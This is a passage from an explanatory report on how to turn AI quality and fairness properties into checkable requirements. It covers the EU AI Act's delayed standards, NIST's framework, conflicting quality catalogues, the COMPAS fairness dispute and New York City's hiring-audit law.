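Lawmakers also postponed the deadlines. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026), cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. This date applies to the bank, since the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

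The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The date changes are largely cosmetic, because they postpone the difficulty of deciding what is "appropriate" without resolving it. But another change matters a lot for fairness. Finding out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing who belongs to it, and EU law puts ethnic origin, health and religion in a special category of data that organisations normally may not process. The original Act made a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems that need such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this exception, under the same strict safeguards, to deployers and to other AI systems. A bank that bought its loan model from a contractor can now, where strictly necessary,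 use such data about its own customers to check the model for bias.

Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the whole process. It was published in July 2026 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. According to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), it supports Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its work. A contractor can therefore use it to show that it has an orderly procedure for deciding how to test for bias, but there is no harmonised standard yet for the test itself.

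The rest were still under development in October 2026, by the European Parliament's account. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards authorities issued in July, lists separate drafts on these subjects:

- bias (prEN 18283) and data sets (prEN 18284);
- logging, transparency and human oversight (parts 1, 2 and 3 of prEN 18229);
- risk management (prEN 18228) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282).

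It is harder to tell which draft standard covers accuracy and robustness. In an earlier sheet from the same Portail Qualité, they were the subject of part 2 of prEN 18229. In the July sheet, part 2 is about transparency, and no general draft on accuracy or robustness is listed, though there is one on the accuracy of computer vision systems. The sheet names only 17 of the committee's 35 projects, so it may omit a general draft. Either way, providers have no finished European standard that explains what "appropriate" robustness means.

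The Luxembourg sheet lists published ISO/IEC documents on several of these subjects, namely the robustness of neural networks, unwanted bias and explainability. A provider can borrow methods from them, but the JRC brief points out that a document containing only guidance and recommendations can't give a presumption of conformity.

### The American framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Using it is voluntary. According to the framework, a trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics:

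- valid and reliable, which includes accuracy and robustness;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

For the last one, NIST doesn't promise the absence of bias, and it warns that a system can still be unfair after its developers have reduced harmful bias. For instance, predictions may be roughly balanced between groups while people with disabilities can't use the system. NIST also acknowledges that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications.

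NIST separates three terms that other lists often mix up. Transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why, including what the result means for the user. Under these definitions, the bank's refusal letter has to provide interpretability.

NIST says organisations have to balance the seven characteristics "based on the AI system's context of use". It adds that not every characteristic matters in every setting and that dealing with each separately won't make a system trustworthy. In one of its examples of a trade-off, techniques that protect privacy reduce accuracy when data are scarce, which can in turn affect fairness. A bank with few customers from a minority group could easily face this trade-off.

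The framework then describes four kinds of activity, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates its system for each of the characteristics and documents the results. It also has to show that the remaining risk stays within its "risk tolerance". The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so a bank could set the tolerance at almost any level and still follow it.

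The EU's AI Act also allows some balancing, as Article 9 refers to "an appropriate balance" in how a provider implements the requirements. But a European provider still has to satisfy all of them, while an American company may decide that some characteristics hardly matter for its product.

A voluntary list can have legal effect. Texas passed an AI law in 2025 that gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's companion document on generative AI or another recognised framework. The NIST document, published in July 2024, describes 12 risks, including false information, harmful bias and environmental damage.

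In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST could do this and keep the names of all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The revision would most clearly affect a passage that gives priority to workforce diversity in managing AI risks. The effect on fairness is harder to predict, because the 2023 text explains fairness partly in terms of equity. An organisation that had copied the seven names into its own requirements, without stating measures or limits, might find that their official meaning had changed.

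### Who should decide how much bias is acceptable?

StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes a draft European standard that covers bias in the data and bias from design choices in the algorithm. The standard is therefore broader than Article 10. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This phrase gives companies considerable say in what the standard treats as bias, since read on its own it would let them exclude a particular bias by not specifying that it is unwanted. However, the word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and discrimination remains illegal whatever a specification contains.

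Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, objects to leaving such matters to the standards bodies. In 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Its main legal argument was that the EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since a 2016 ruling, so the people who write them should work as openly as lawmakers. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release meeting minutes.

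It also thinks large companies dominate the work. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article about the group's research, reports that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The figures come from one side of the dispute and don't show who wrote or changed which passage. But people who sell or use loan models have an interest in lenient rules on fairness for loan applicants.

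In its reply, the European Commission defends the division of labour. Since 1985, EU laws have set only the essential requirements and left technical details to standards. The Commission calls standardisation a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based", and it has no power to interfere with the technical content. But it writes the request, seven of its officials follow the committee's work without voting, and it checks each finished standard against the law before publishing the reference. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

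ETUC explains that people and organisations in the member countries can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, even if they don't belong to a standards body. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the quality-management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

The Commission's defence works well for technical details. Statisticians are probably better placed than members of parliament to decide whether a tester should use bootstrapping or a Wilson interval on 42 photographs. But statistical skill can't show which limit is right. Suppose one bank allows a gap of 3 percentage points between the refusal rates of creditworthy women and men, and another allows 10. Testers can check a model against either limit, but the second would let it refuse 20% of the women and 10% of the men.

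The Commission's final check is weakest on this point because its officials compare a standard with the Act, and the Act contains no figure for an acceptable gap. They could reject a standard that ignored discrimination altogether, but they would have much less basis for rejecting one that was merely lenient.

Taking the question away from the committee leaves open who should answer it. Parliament could set limits for particular uses, such as lending, and voters could then hold its members responsible. But it would need to do this for many kinds of system, and amending the law takes a long time. If the standard leaves the limit to the provider, as the JRC brief suggests it mostly will, the committee hands the value judgement to a company that may profit from a loose limit. The US takes roughly the same position. A committee might do better if it fixed the testing method and made each provider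 publish its limit and its reasons, so that applicants, regulators and courts could challenge them.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has ruled on openness but not on who should make the value judgements. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called the lack of public access significant because of the standards' legal status and their potential impact on fundamental rights. On 25 November she closed the case without finding maladministration. Two days later, she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she wanted the Commission to make the process more transparent. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but it has not decided whether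 the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. A declined applicant may therefore be able to read the final standard on bias but not find out who argued for its wording.

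## Where the catalogues agree and where they conflict

A bank that wants to specify fairness, robustness, explainability, privacy and safety can choose from at least six lists. They are Habibullah and colleagues' interview-based catalogue, De Martino and Palomba's research review, the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059, the Software Engineering Institute's *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, and the seven characteristics in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). In the table, "yes" means the property has its own entry.

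| | Interview-based catalogue | Research review | ISO/IEC 25059 | Component model | EU AI Act | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Yes, under ethics | Yes, under sustainability | In a note on societal and ethical risk | Yes, under responsible AI | As bias, mainly under data (Article 10) | Yes |
| Robustness | No; the nearest entry is fault tolerance | Yes, under resiliency | Yes, under reliability | Yes, under continued operation | Yes, with accuracy and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Part of "valid and reliable" |
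| Explainability | Yes, under understanding decisions | Yes, under usability | In the same note | Yes, under confidence | No; Article 13 covers information for deployers | Yes, with interpretability |
| Privacy | Yes, under protection | Yes, under resiliency | In the same note | Yes, under security and privacy | Mostly left to data-protection law | Yes |
| Safety | Yes, under protection | Yes, under resiliency | As health and safety risk, under freedom from risk | As health and safety risk, under responsible AI | As a risk to manage (Article 9) | Yes |
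| Applied to | The whole system and often its parts | Mostly the model | The whole system | The learned component | High-risk systems and their providers | The system and the organisation using it |
| Measure and limit supplied | No | No | No; separate guidance on testing | No; example tests in a separate tool | No; the provider sets them | No; the organisation sets them |

The catalogues agree most in the bottom row. The bank will have to find its own measure and limit for all five properties, whichever list it picks. The component model comes closest to helping, because the test catalogue in MLTE, the institute's testing tool, has at least one example for every attribute.

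ISO/IEC 25059 and the AI Act both include robustness, but neither has an entry for fairness, explainability or privacy, partly because other standards and laws cover them.

### Agreement that comes from shared sources

Four of the six lists have an entry for fairness, but these lists are not all independent, because some copied from others. Habibullah and colleagues define performance as the ability to act "within defined time or throughput bounds", and De Martino and Palomba use the same sentence. The component model's definitions of domain adaptability and testability are also nearly identical to those from Gothenburg.

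The institute's researchers say they copied the attributes word for word from their sources before merging them. Because one of those sources was the Gothenburg interview study, any agreement between the component model and the interview-based catalogue is weak evidence that the catalogue was right.

The overlap with ISO also has an older cause. The Gothenburg interviewers showed some practitioners McCall's quality model, which already contained reliability, usability, maintainability and portability. ISO's general software standard includes all four, two of them now under new names. Policy lists also share sources. According to the Responsible AI Institute, NIST partly adapted its definition of an AI system from an OECD recommendation.

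A copied definition can still be good, and some of the agreement is more independent than the copying suggests. De Martino and Palomba didn't include "fairness" in their database search, yet more than a quarter of the papers in their review cover it, which is evidence that researchers work on it. The wording of the definitions is much weaker evidence of a consensus.

### Four kinds of conflict

Some conflicts are about coverage. Suppose the bank's contract tells the contractor to set a limit for every entry in ISO/IEC 25059. The contractor could do so without ever comparing the system's results for men and women, because the standard mentions fairness only in a note. The component model has an entry for fairness, so the contractor would have to write something there, but the entry is mainly a reminder to consider fairness. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software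 Engineering* (2025), which reviews material published outside academic journals, reports that fairness requirements have no universal definition.

Conflicts of definition are harder to notice because both sides use the same word. The bank might want to tell a declined applicant why the model rejected the application, and it might want its engineers to understand how the model works inside. Habibullah and colleagues call the applicant's reason transparency and the engineers' understanding explainability. De Martino and Palomba reverse the terms, using explainability for understanding predictions and transparency for the model's inner workings. In the component model, the applicant needs explainability and the engineers need interpretability. NIST uses those two terms the other way round.

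ISO defines transparency differently, as giving people appropriate information about the system. If the contract says only that the model "shall be transparent", the contractor could supply documents when the bank expected a reason for each refusal, and both could cite a published definition.

A third conflict is over whether a property belongs to the learned component or to the whole system. De Martino and Palomba define fairness as the degree to which a *model* produces unbiased predictions and decisions. Indykov and colleagues, whose list includes only attributes of whole systems, define it as how well a *system* detects and prevents bias that comes from its model.

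Suppose the bank's model refuses 20% of creditworthy women and 10% of creditworthy men. Another part of the system detects the gap and sends the refused women's applications to a loan officer, who approves half of them, so both groups end up with a 10% refusal rate. The model is unfair by De Martino and Palomba's definition, but the system does well by Indykov and colleagues'. Conversely, a system with an unbiased model but no means of detecting bias would score badly on a literal reading of Indykov and colleagues' definition, even though it treats everyone alike.

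The bank can set requirements at both levels. Developers can test 44 groups of attributes on the component, and for 40 of them the institute's researchers thought that the surrounding system also places requirements on the component. The bank could allow the contractor a gap of 10 percentage points and require the finished system to bring it below 3, with a separate test for each requirement.

The lists also differ in how binding they are. De Martino and Palomba describe what researchers study, so nobody has to comply with their definitions. ISO and NIST make recommendations. The AI Act is law, although the duties for a stand-alone system such as the bank's don't apply until December 2027.

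Wording that does little harm in a checklist can be unworkable as a binding requirement. ISO's definition of robustness, for example, refers to "any circumstances". If the AI Act had made that a strict duty, nobody could lawfully have sold a high-risk system that ever makes mistakes. The Act instead requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. If the bank copies ISO's definition into a contract, the definition becomes binding, and the contractor has promised something it can't deliver.

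### One model, several verdicts on robustness

The bank's payslip reader shows how much depends on the choice of list. Suppose the contract requires it to read at least 95% of payslips correctly, including creased and badly lit ones. In testing, it gets these results:

- 99% on clean scans;
- 96% on creased or badly lit payslips;
- 80% on payslips with a new layout, which an employer introduced after the training;
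- 30% on payslips to which a forger has added faint marks that mislead the model.

The reader is robust according to the component model, which requires a component to preserve its functional correctness "under specified fault modes or conditions". The contract specifies creases and bad light, and 96% is above the limit. The contract doesn't mention new layouts, and forgery falls under a separate entry, resistance. The reader would probably also meet Indykov and colleagues' definition. They put robustness under reliability, which they define as performing specified functions "under specified conditions in the fixed domain".

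The same payslip reader is not robust under De Martino and Palomba's definition, which includes "adversarial conditions", because a forger creates such conditions. It also falls short of ISO/IEC 25059, where "any circumstances" covers both the forgeries and the new layout. Under ISO's later evaluation guidance, robustness is measured in normal operation, so the reader could pass if the bank decides that new layouts are not normal. That decision would be lenient, because employers change their payslips often.

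The policy lists divide the problem differently. The EU's 2019 guidelines put resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety", so the forgeries count against the reader in that category. The AI Act names cybersecurity separately from robustness, and NIST lists "secure and resilient" as a separate characteristic. Under either the Act or NIST's list, a team could report good robustness and record the forgeries as a security problem. The provider would still have to argue that 80% on new layouts is appropriate.

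The four results cannot be judged against the interview-based catalogue. Its closest entry is fault tolerance, meaning whether a system keeps running when one of its components fails, and the bank would have to test that separately, for example by switching off a server.

Even the drop from 99% to 96% is open to dispute. De Martino and Palomba ask whether a model can "maintain its performance", and on a strict reading this one can't. A rival that reads 90% of payslips, whether clean or creased, does maintain its performance, although the bank could never use it. The component model reverses this ranking because it defines functional correctness as meeting the system's requirements, and only the 99% reader meets the 95% minimum for creased payslips. A requirement for robustness should therefore state a minimum accuracy under the difficult conditions as well as a maximum loss.

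People who agree on a definition of robustness can still disagree about what evidence it requires. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview of ways to assess neural networks, treats robustness as maintaining performance when inputs or operating conditions vary. In a later part of the same series, ISO/IEC (2023) explain that statistical analysis can demonstrate this ability, but proving it takes formal analysis, meaning mathematical reasoning about the network itself. For a network that reads payslips, a test on 1,000 creased ones would count as a demonstration. A bank that asked for proof would need formal analysis, and would first have to define "creased" mathematically.

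### How others have compared the lists

*A Systematic Mapping of Quality Models for AI Systems, Software and Components* (Ali, Yap and colleagues, 2022) found ten quality models in a search of four databases. Ali and colleagues classed five as models for AI software, five for AI systems (which can include hardware) and none for components. Privacy and security appeared most often in the models. Researchers had tested only two of the ten empirically, and Ali and colleagues found no quantitative methods of evaluation. They concluded that the field still needs a comprehensive model with metrics.

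Ali and colleagues' count of zero models for components depends on how they sorted the models. One of their five system-level models is by Siebert and colleagues. According to the institute's researchers, that work lists attributes for the trained model and its data as well as for the system. Ali and colleagues also cite Siebert and colleagues for their definition of a machine-learning component. So attributes for components existed in 2022, but apparently in lists that also included attributes of the whole system.

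Hamdani and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, compared what researchers complain about. They assigned each of their 33 studies to one of six categories of challenge:

- limitations in existing models for assessing quality (13 studies);
- problems in managing non-functional requirements (6);
- a lack of development methods that take quality into account (6);
- inadequate quality assurance (5);
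- limitations in the frameworks organisations use to manage quality (1);
- other problems that cut across these areas (2).

One study reports that ISO/IEC 25059 doesn't fully cover what the AI Act requires. Another argues that the quality-in-use model behind the standard overlooks some of the people a system affects. A declined loan applicant who never uses the bank's software would be an example.

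Hamdani and colleagues consider the work on non-functional requirements the best grounded in industrial practice. But three of the six studies in that category come from Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, including the practitioner study behind the interview-based catalogue and the interviews about trade-offs at four Swedish firms. Shared sources affect reviews too, because one active research group can make an area look well supported.

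Governments and standards bodies compare lists with "crosswalks", tables that match the items in one framework to those in another. NIST's *Crosswalk*, dated January 2023 and marked as a draft for comment, matches NIST's seven characteristics to the OECD recommendation, the AI Act as then proposed, a US executive order on AI in the federal government, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

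Some of the matches are very loose. The crosswalk pairs NIST's characteristic of fairness with "non-discrimination" in the proposed AI Act and with "lawful and respectful of our Nation's values" in the executive order. It also pairs privacy with that phrase from the order. A federal agency could use the table to decide where to start reading, but it couldn't conclude that a system which satisfies the executive order is fair in NIST's sense. Two of the columns barely cover robustness. Next to "valid and reliable", the executive order has "accurate, reliable, and effective" and the Blueprint has validity, accuracy and reliability. Neither entry covers what happens when conditions change.

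NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen more crosswalks, from contributors that include Microsoft and public bodies in Singapore, Japan and South Korea. NIST warns that a listing is not an endorsement and doesn't imply that either framework fully covers the other. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* says the Singaporean crosswalk is meant to show organisations how adopting one framework can help them meet the criteria of the other. This can save a company that sells in both Singapore and the United States a lot of duplicate paperwork.

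Many crosswalks compare procedures rather than properties. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), from an American committee for information technology standards, pairs NIST's "govern" activity with clauses on leadership, resources and responsibilities in an ISO standard on risk management. A compliance manager would find this useful, but a tester couldn't use it to find out whether "robustness" has the same meaning in two documents. Japan's AI Safety Institute took the more promising approach of publishing a separate crosswalk on terminology in April 2024, five months before one on concepts. NIST's list of crosswalks, whose newest entries are from August 2025, includes none to ISO/IEC 25059.

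### One vocabulary or several lists?

One response to these conflicts is to demand a single vocabulary. In December 2022, the EU and the US planned work towards one through their Trade and Technology Council. They wanted "interoperable definitions" of terms such as risk, bias, robustness, safety and interpretability, to give both sides a common basis for standards and policies (TTC, 2022). Hamdani and colleagues likewise want researchers, companies and standards bodies to work together on comprehensive quality assessments. A single vocabulary appeals to people because two organisations that sign the same sentence, as the bank and its contractor did, should have agreed to the same thing.

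The other response is that different users need different lists. A contractor has no use for an entry it can't test, so the institute's researchers were right to leave out co-existence. A regulator needs duties it can enforce against a particular company, and a researcher surveying the field needs every name that appears in it. Merging these lists would produce something like the 163 attributes the institute started with, which its own researchers found too repetitive to use. When Indykov and colleagues showed their list to six experts, one said that the choice of terms matters less than specific metrics and ways to achieve the qualities.

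The evidence mostly supports keeping several catalogues but agreeing on one meaning for each term. Differences in coverage, level and force usually help somebody, but nobody benefits when "transparency" means the reason for a refusal in one catalogue and the inner workings of the model in another. Shared definitions would prevent this misunderstanding, though they would not change the bottom row of the table. The TTC's term "interoperable" is sensible here because it allows catalogues to differ as long as people can translate between them.

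Agreement on terms may take a long time, since ISO's own documents variously tie robustness to "any", "varying" and "normal operational" conditions. Meanwhile, the bank can leave the disputed word out of its requirement and write that every refusal letter shall name the two facts about the applicant that lowered the score most. A tester can check this without deciding whether to call it transparency, explainability or interpretability.

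## Fairness as a checkable requirement: a recidivism score

The bank can replace the word "fairness" with a measure in the same way. But researchers have proposed several measures of fairness, and a system that meets one may be unable to meet another. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and software from the developer, Northpointe, turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. A fairness test needs only the scores and a record of what happened afterwards, so it works the same way whether a person wrote the scoring formula or an algorithm learned it.

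### The same counts, two verdicts

In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica tested the score in Broward County, Florida, where judges mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public-records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

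| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged (5 or more) | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged (5 or more) | 1,369 | 505 |

Three common measures of fairness give different results on these counts:

- Demographic parity requires the score to flag the same share of each group. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones.
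- Equalised odds requires two error rates to be equal. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags, which was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, which was 28% and 48%.
- Predictive parity requires a flag to mean the same thing in each group. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who reoffend, was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones.

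ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, in its *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion and argues that the score satisfies predictive parity. Both could be right about the numbers, because they were measuring different things. The bank's requirement at the start, which compared refusal rates among customers who repaid, follows ProPublica's approach, since it covers the false-positive half of equalised odds.

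Northpointe's claim depends on a tolerance that nobody had set. With these counts, the 95% interval for the gap in PPV runs from about 0 to 8 percentage points. If the county had required proof that the gap was below 5 points, Northpointe couldn't have supplied it.

The claim also depends on the choice of groups. ProPublica found that about 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women rated high risk. So the score comes close to predictive parity between Black and white defendants but fails it between men and women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

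### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are linked by simple arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* reoffend:

1. The group contains *pN* reoffenders, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them.
2. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. For each correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
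3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical, and any difference in *p* must show up in the FPR. Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 30%:

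| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total (correct flags ÷ 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The developer could try to lower group A's false-positive rate to 17%. To keep the PPV at 60%, the score would have to miss 74% of group A's reoffenders instead of 40%. If the developer keeps the FNR at 40%, the PPV in group A rises to 78%, and a flag no longer indicates the same probability of reoffending in both groups.

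In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's definition. With the same PPV and FNR as white defendants, Black defendants would still have had a false-positive rate of 38%, against 23% for white defendants. The difference in recorded reoffending therefore accounts for much of the gap ProPublica reported. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance also remains at a cut-off of 7, which some critics preferred because they thought ProPublica's was too low.

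Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, without any cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- Within each group, the scores mean what they say, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend (calibration).
- Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
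- Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal reoffending rates. In the second case, a developer can always meet them by giving everybody the same score, but that score is useless. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without software.

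Chouldechova's identity is slightly less restrictive. If a score never flags a non-reoffender, the FPR is zero in both groups, even if the score misses some reoffenders. No court is likely to have such a score, since about 39% of the people whom COMPAS flagged in Broward County did not reoffend.

### Ways of responding to the conflict

One response is to settle for approximate fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this has limits too: the closer a score comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer the situation must be to perfect prediction or equal rates. But a fairly wide tolerance can help. Suppose the county uses a stricter cut-off for group A and a looser one for group B, with these results:

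- In group A, the score flags 275 of the 500 reoffenders and 165 of the 500 non-reoffenders.
- In group B, it flags 195 of the 300 reoffenders and 161 of the 700 non-reoffenders.

Both error rates now differ by 10 points and the PPVs by about 8. A county that accepts gaps of 10 points would have a workable compromise. But it could treat two people with the same score differently because they belong to different groups, and many people would call that unfair too.

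Another response is to choose the measure according to the harm. Chouldechova works out what happens when a flag leads to a harsher penalty. If judges held every flagged defendant for an extra 30 days, then among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants in Broward County would spend 30 × (0.449 − 0.235) ≈ 6.4 more days in jail on average than white defendants. This is a good reason to limit the gap in false-positive rates. But Chouldechova points out that some agencies use risk scores to decide whom to help. There, a flag is a benefit and the people who lose out are the reoffenders the score misses, so the false-negative rate matters more.

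A single decision can harm several kinds of people. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that the score may serve judges well and still look very different to defendants who are wrongly flagged. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, which the PPV measures. Future victims matter too, and Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Those estimates don't settle how to divide the errors between groups, but they make it hard to defend a requirement that covers only false positives.

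The most serious objection is that the labels in ProPublica's records show arrests rather than offences. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in each group, but police arrest 400 in one group and 250 in the other. The records then show reoffending rates of 40% and 25%, although the true rate is 50% in both. A score could be perfectly calibrated to these records and still exaggerate the difference between the groups. No test that uses only these records can reveal this, so the county would need other evidence, such as victim surveys.

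Ordinary data errors matter too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing mistake by ProPublica had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, but it changes the PPV. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but testing Northpointe's claim requires the corrected data.

### Writing the requirement

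Suppose the county decides that its main concern is jailing people who would not have reoffended. It could write:

*Among defendants whom the county released before trial and whom police did not arrest for a new offence within two years, the share with a score of 5 or more shall differ between Black and white defendants by less than 5 percentage points in either direction. The vendor shall show this with 95% confidence, on at least 2,900 such defendants in each group from the county's most recent complete records.*

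The figure of 2,900 comes from a standard calculation. Suppose the score flags about 30% of non-reoffenders and the true gap is 2 points, which is 3 points inside the limit. To give this score an 80% chance of passing, each group needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

people, where 1.645 reflects the 95% confidence and 0.84 the 80% chance. ProPublica's two years of data contained only 1,795 Black and 1,488 white non-reoffenders. With samples of that size, the same score would pass only about 59% of the time, so even a large county may have to wait several years or pool its data with its neighbours'. COMPAS, with a gap of 21 points, would fail with either sample.

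A vendor could meet the requirement as worded by wrongly flagging more white defendants until their false-positive rate also reached 45%, which would help nobody. A score that flags people at random would also pass. The county should therefore cap the false-positive rate for each group, for example at 25%, and set a minimum share of reoffenders that the score must identify.

Two testers with the same records should now reach the same verdict. But they cannot tell the county whether it picked the right requirement:

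- It compares Black and white defendants and ignores the difference between men and women.
- It treats an arrest as proof of reoffending, and it leaves out the people whom judges kept in jail.
- It allows a gap of 5 points, when it could have allowed 2 or 10.
- It gives up predictive parity. If Black defendants in Broward County had had the same error rates as white ones, 70% of flagged Black defendants would have reoffended, against 59% of flagged white defendants.

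As with the bank's limit on refusals, no calculation can make these choices, so the county should record who made them and why.

### A law that prescribes the measure

The EU's AI Act lets providers choose how to measure bias, but New York City prescribes a measure for hiring software. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that plays a decisive part in screening job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

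The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get the "impact ratio". If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

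In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio. It is practical because it doesn't require data on job performance, which an employer never has for the applicants it rejected. But without that data, it can't show whether the tool picks good candidates, and a tool that chose at random would score close to 1 in a large sample.

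People usually judge the ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination and that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

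Their illustration shows one reason to apply the rule carefully. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is exactly 0.8. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so women could face a severe disadvantage or none at all. The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates when selection rates are high. A tool that moves 95% of men and 80% of women forward has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although it rejects women four times as often as men.

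Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The department refers employers to federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws and passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 therefore mainly requires measurement and disclosure, and whether a result is unlawful depends on other laws.

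This division has some merit, since if the law set a tolerance as well as the groups and the measure, an employer with a ratio of 0.81 might present an official pass as proof that its tool is fair. But the department also hasn't set a level of statistical significance, and the rule sets no minimum sample size. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. The auditor may leave this ratio out because the group makes up less than 2% of the data.

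### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audits under the law and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can happen even when low ratios are rare, because an audit can contain many ratios. The city's example has 23. An earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite found that 96% of the ratios in 13 audit reports were above 0.8. If each of 23 ratios independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would have at least one that did.

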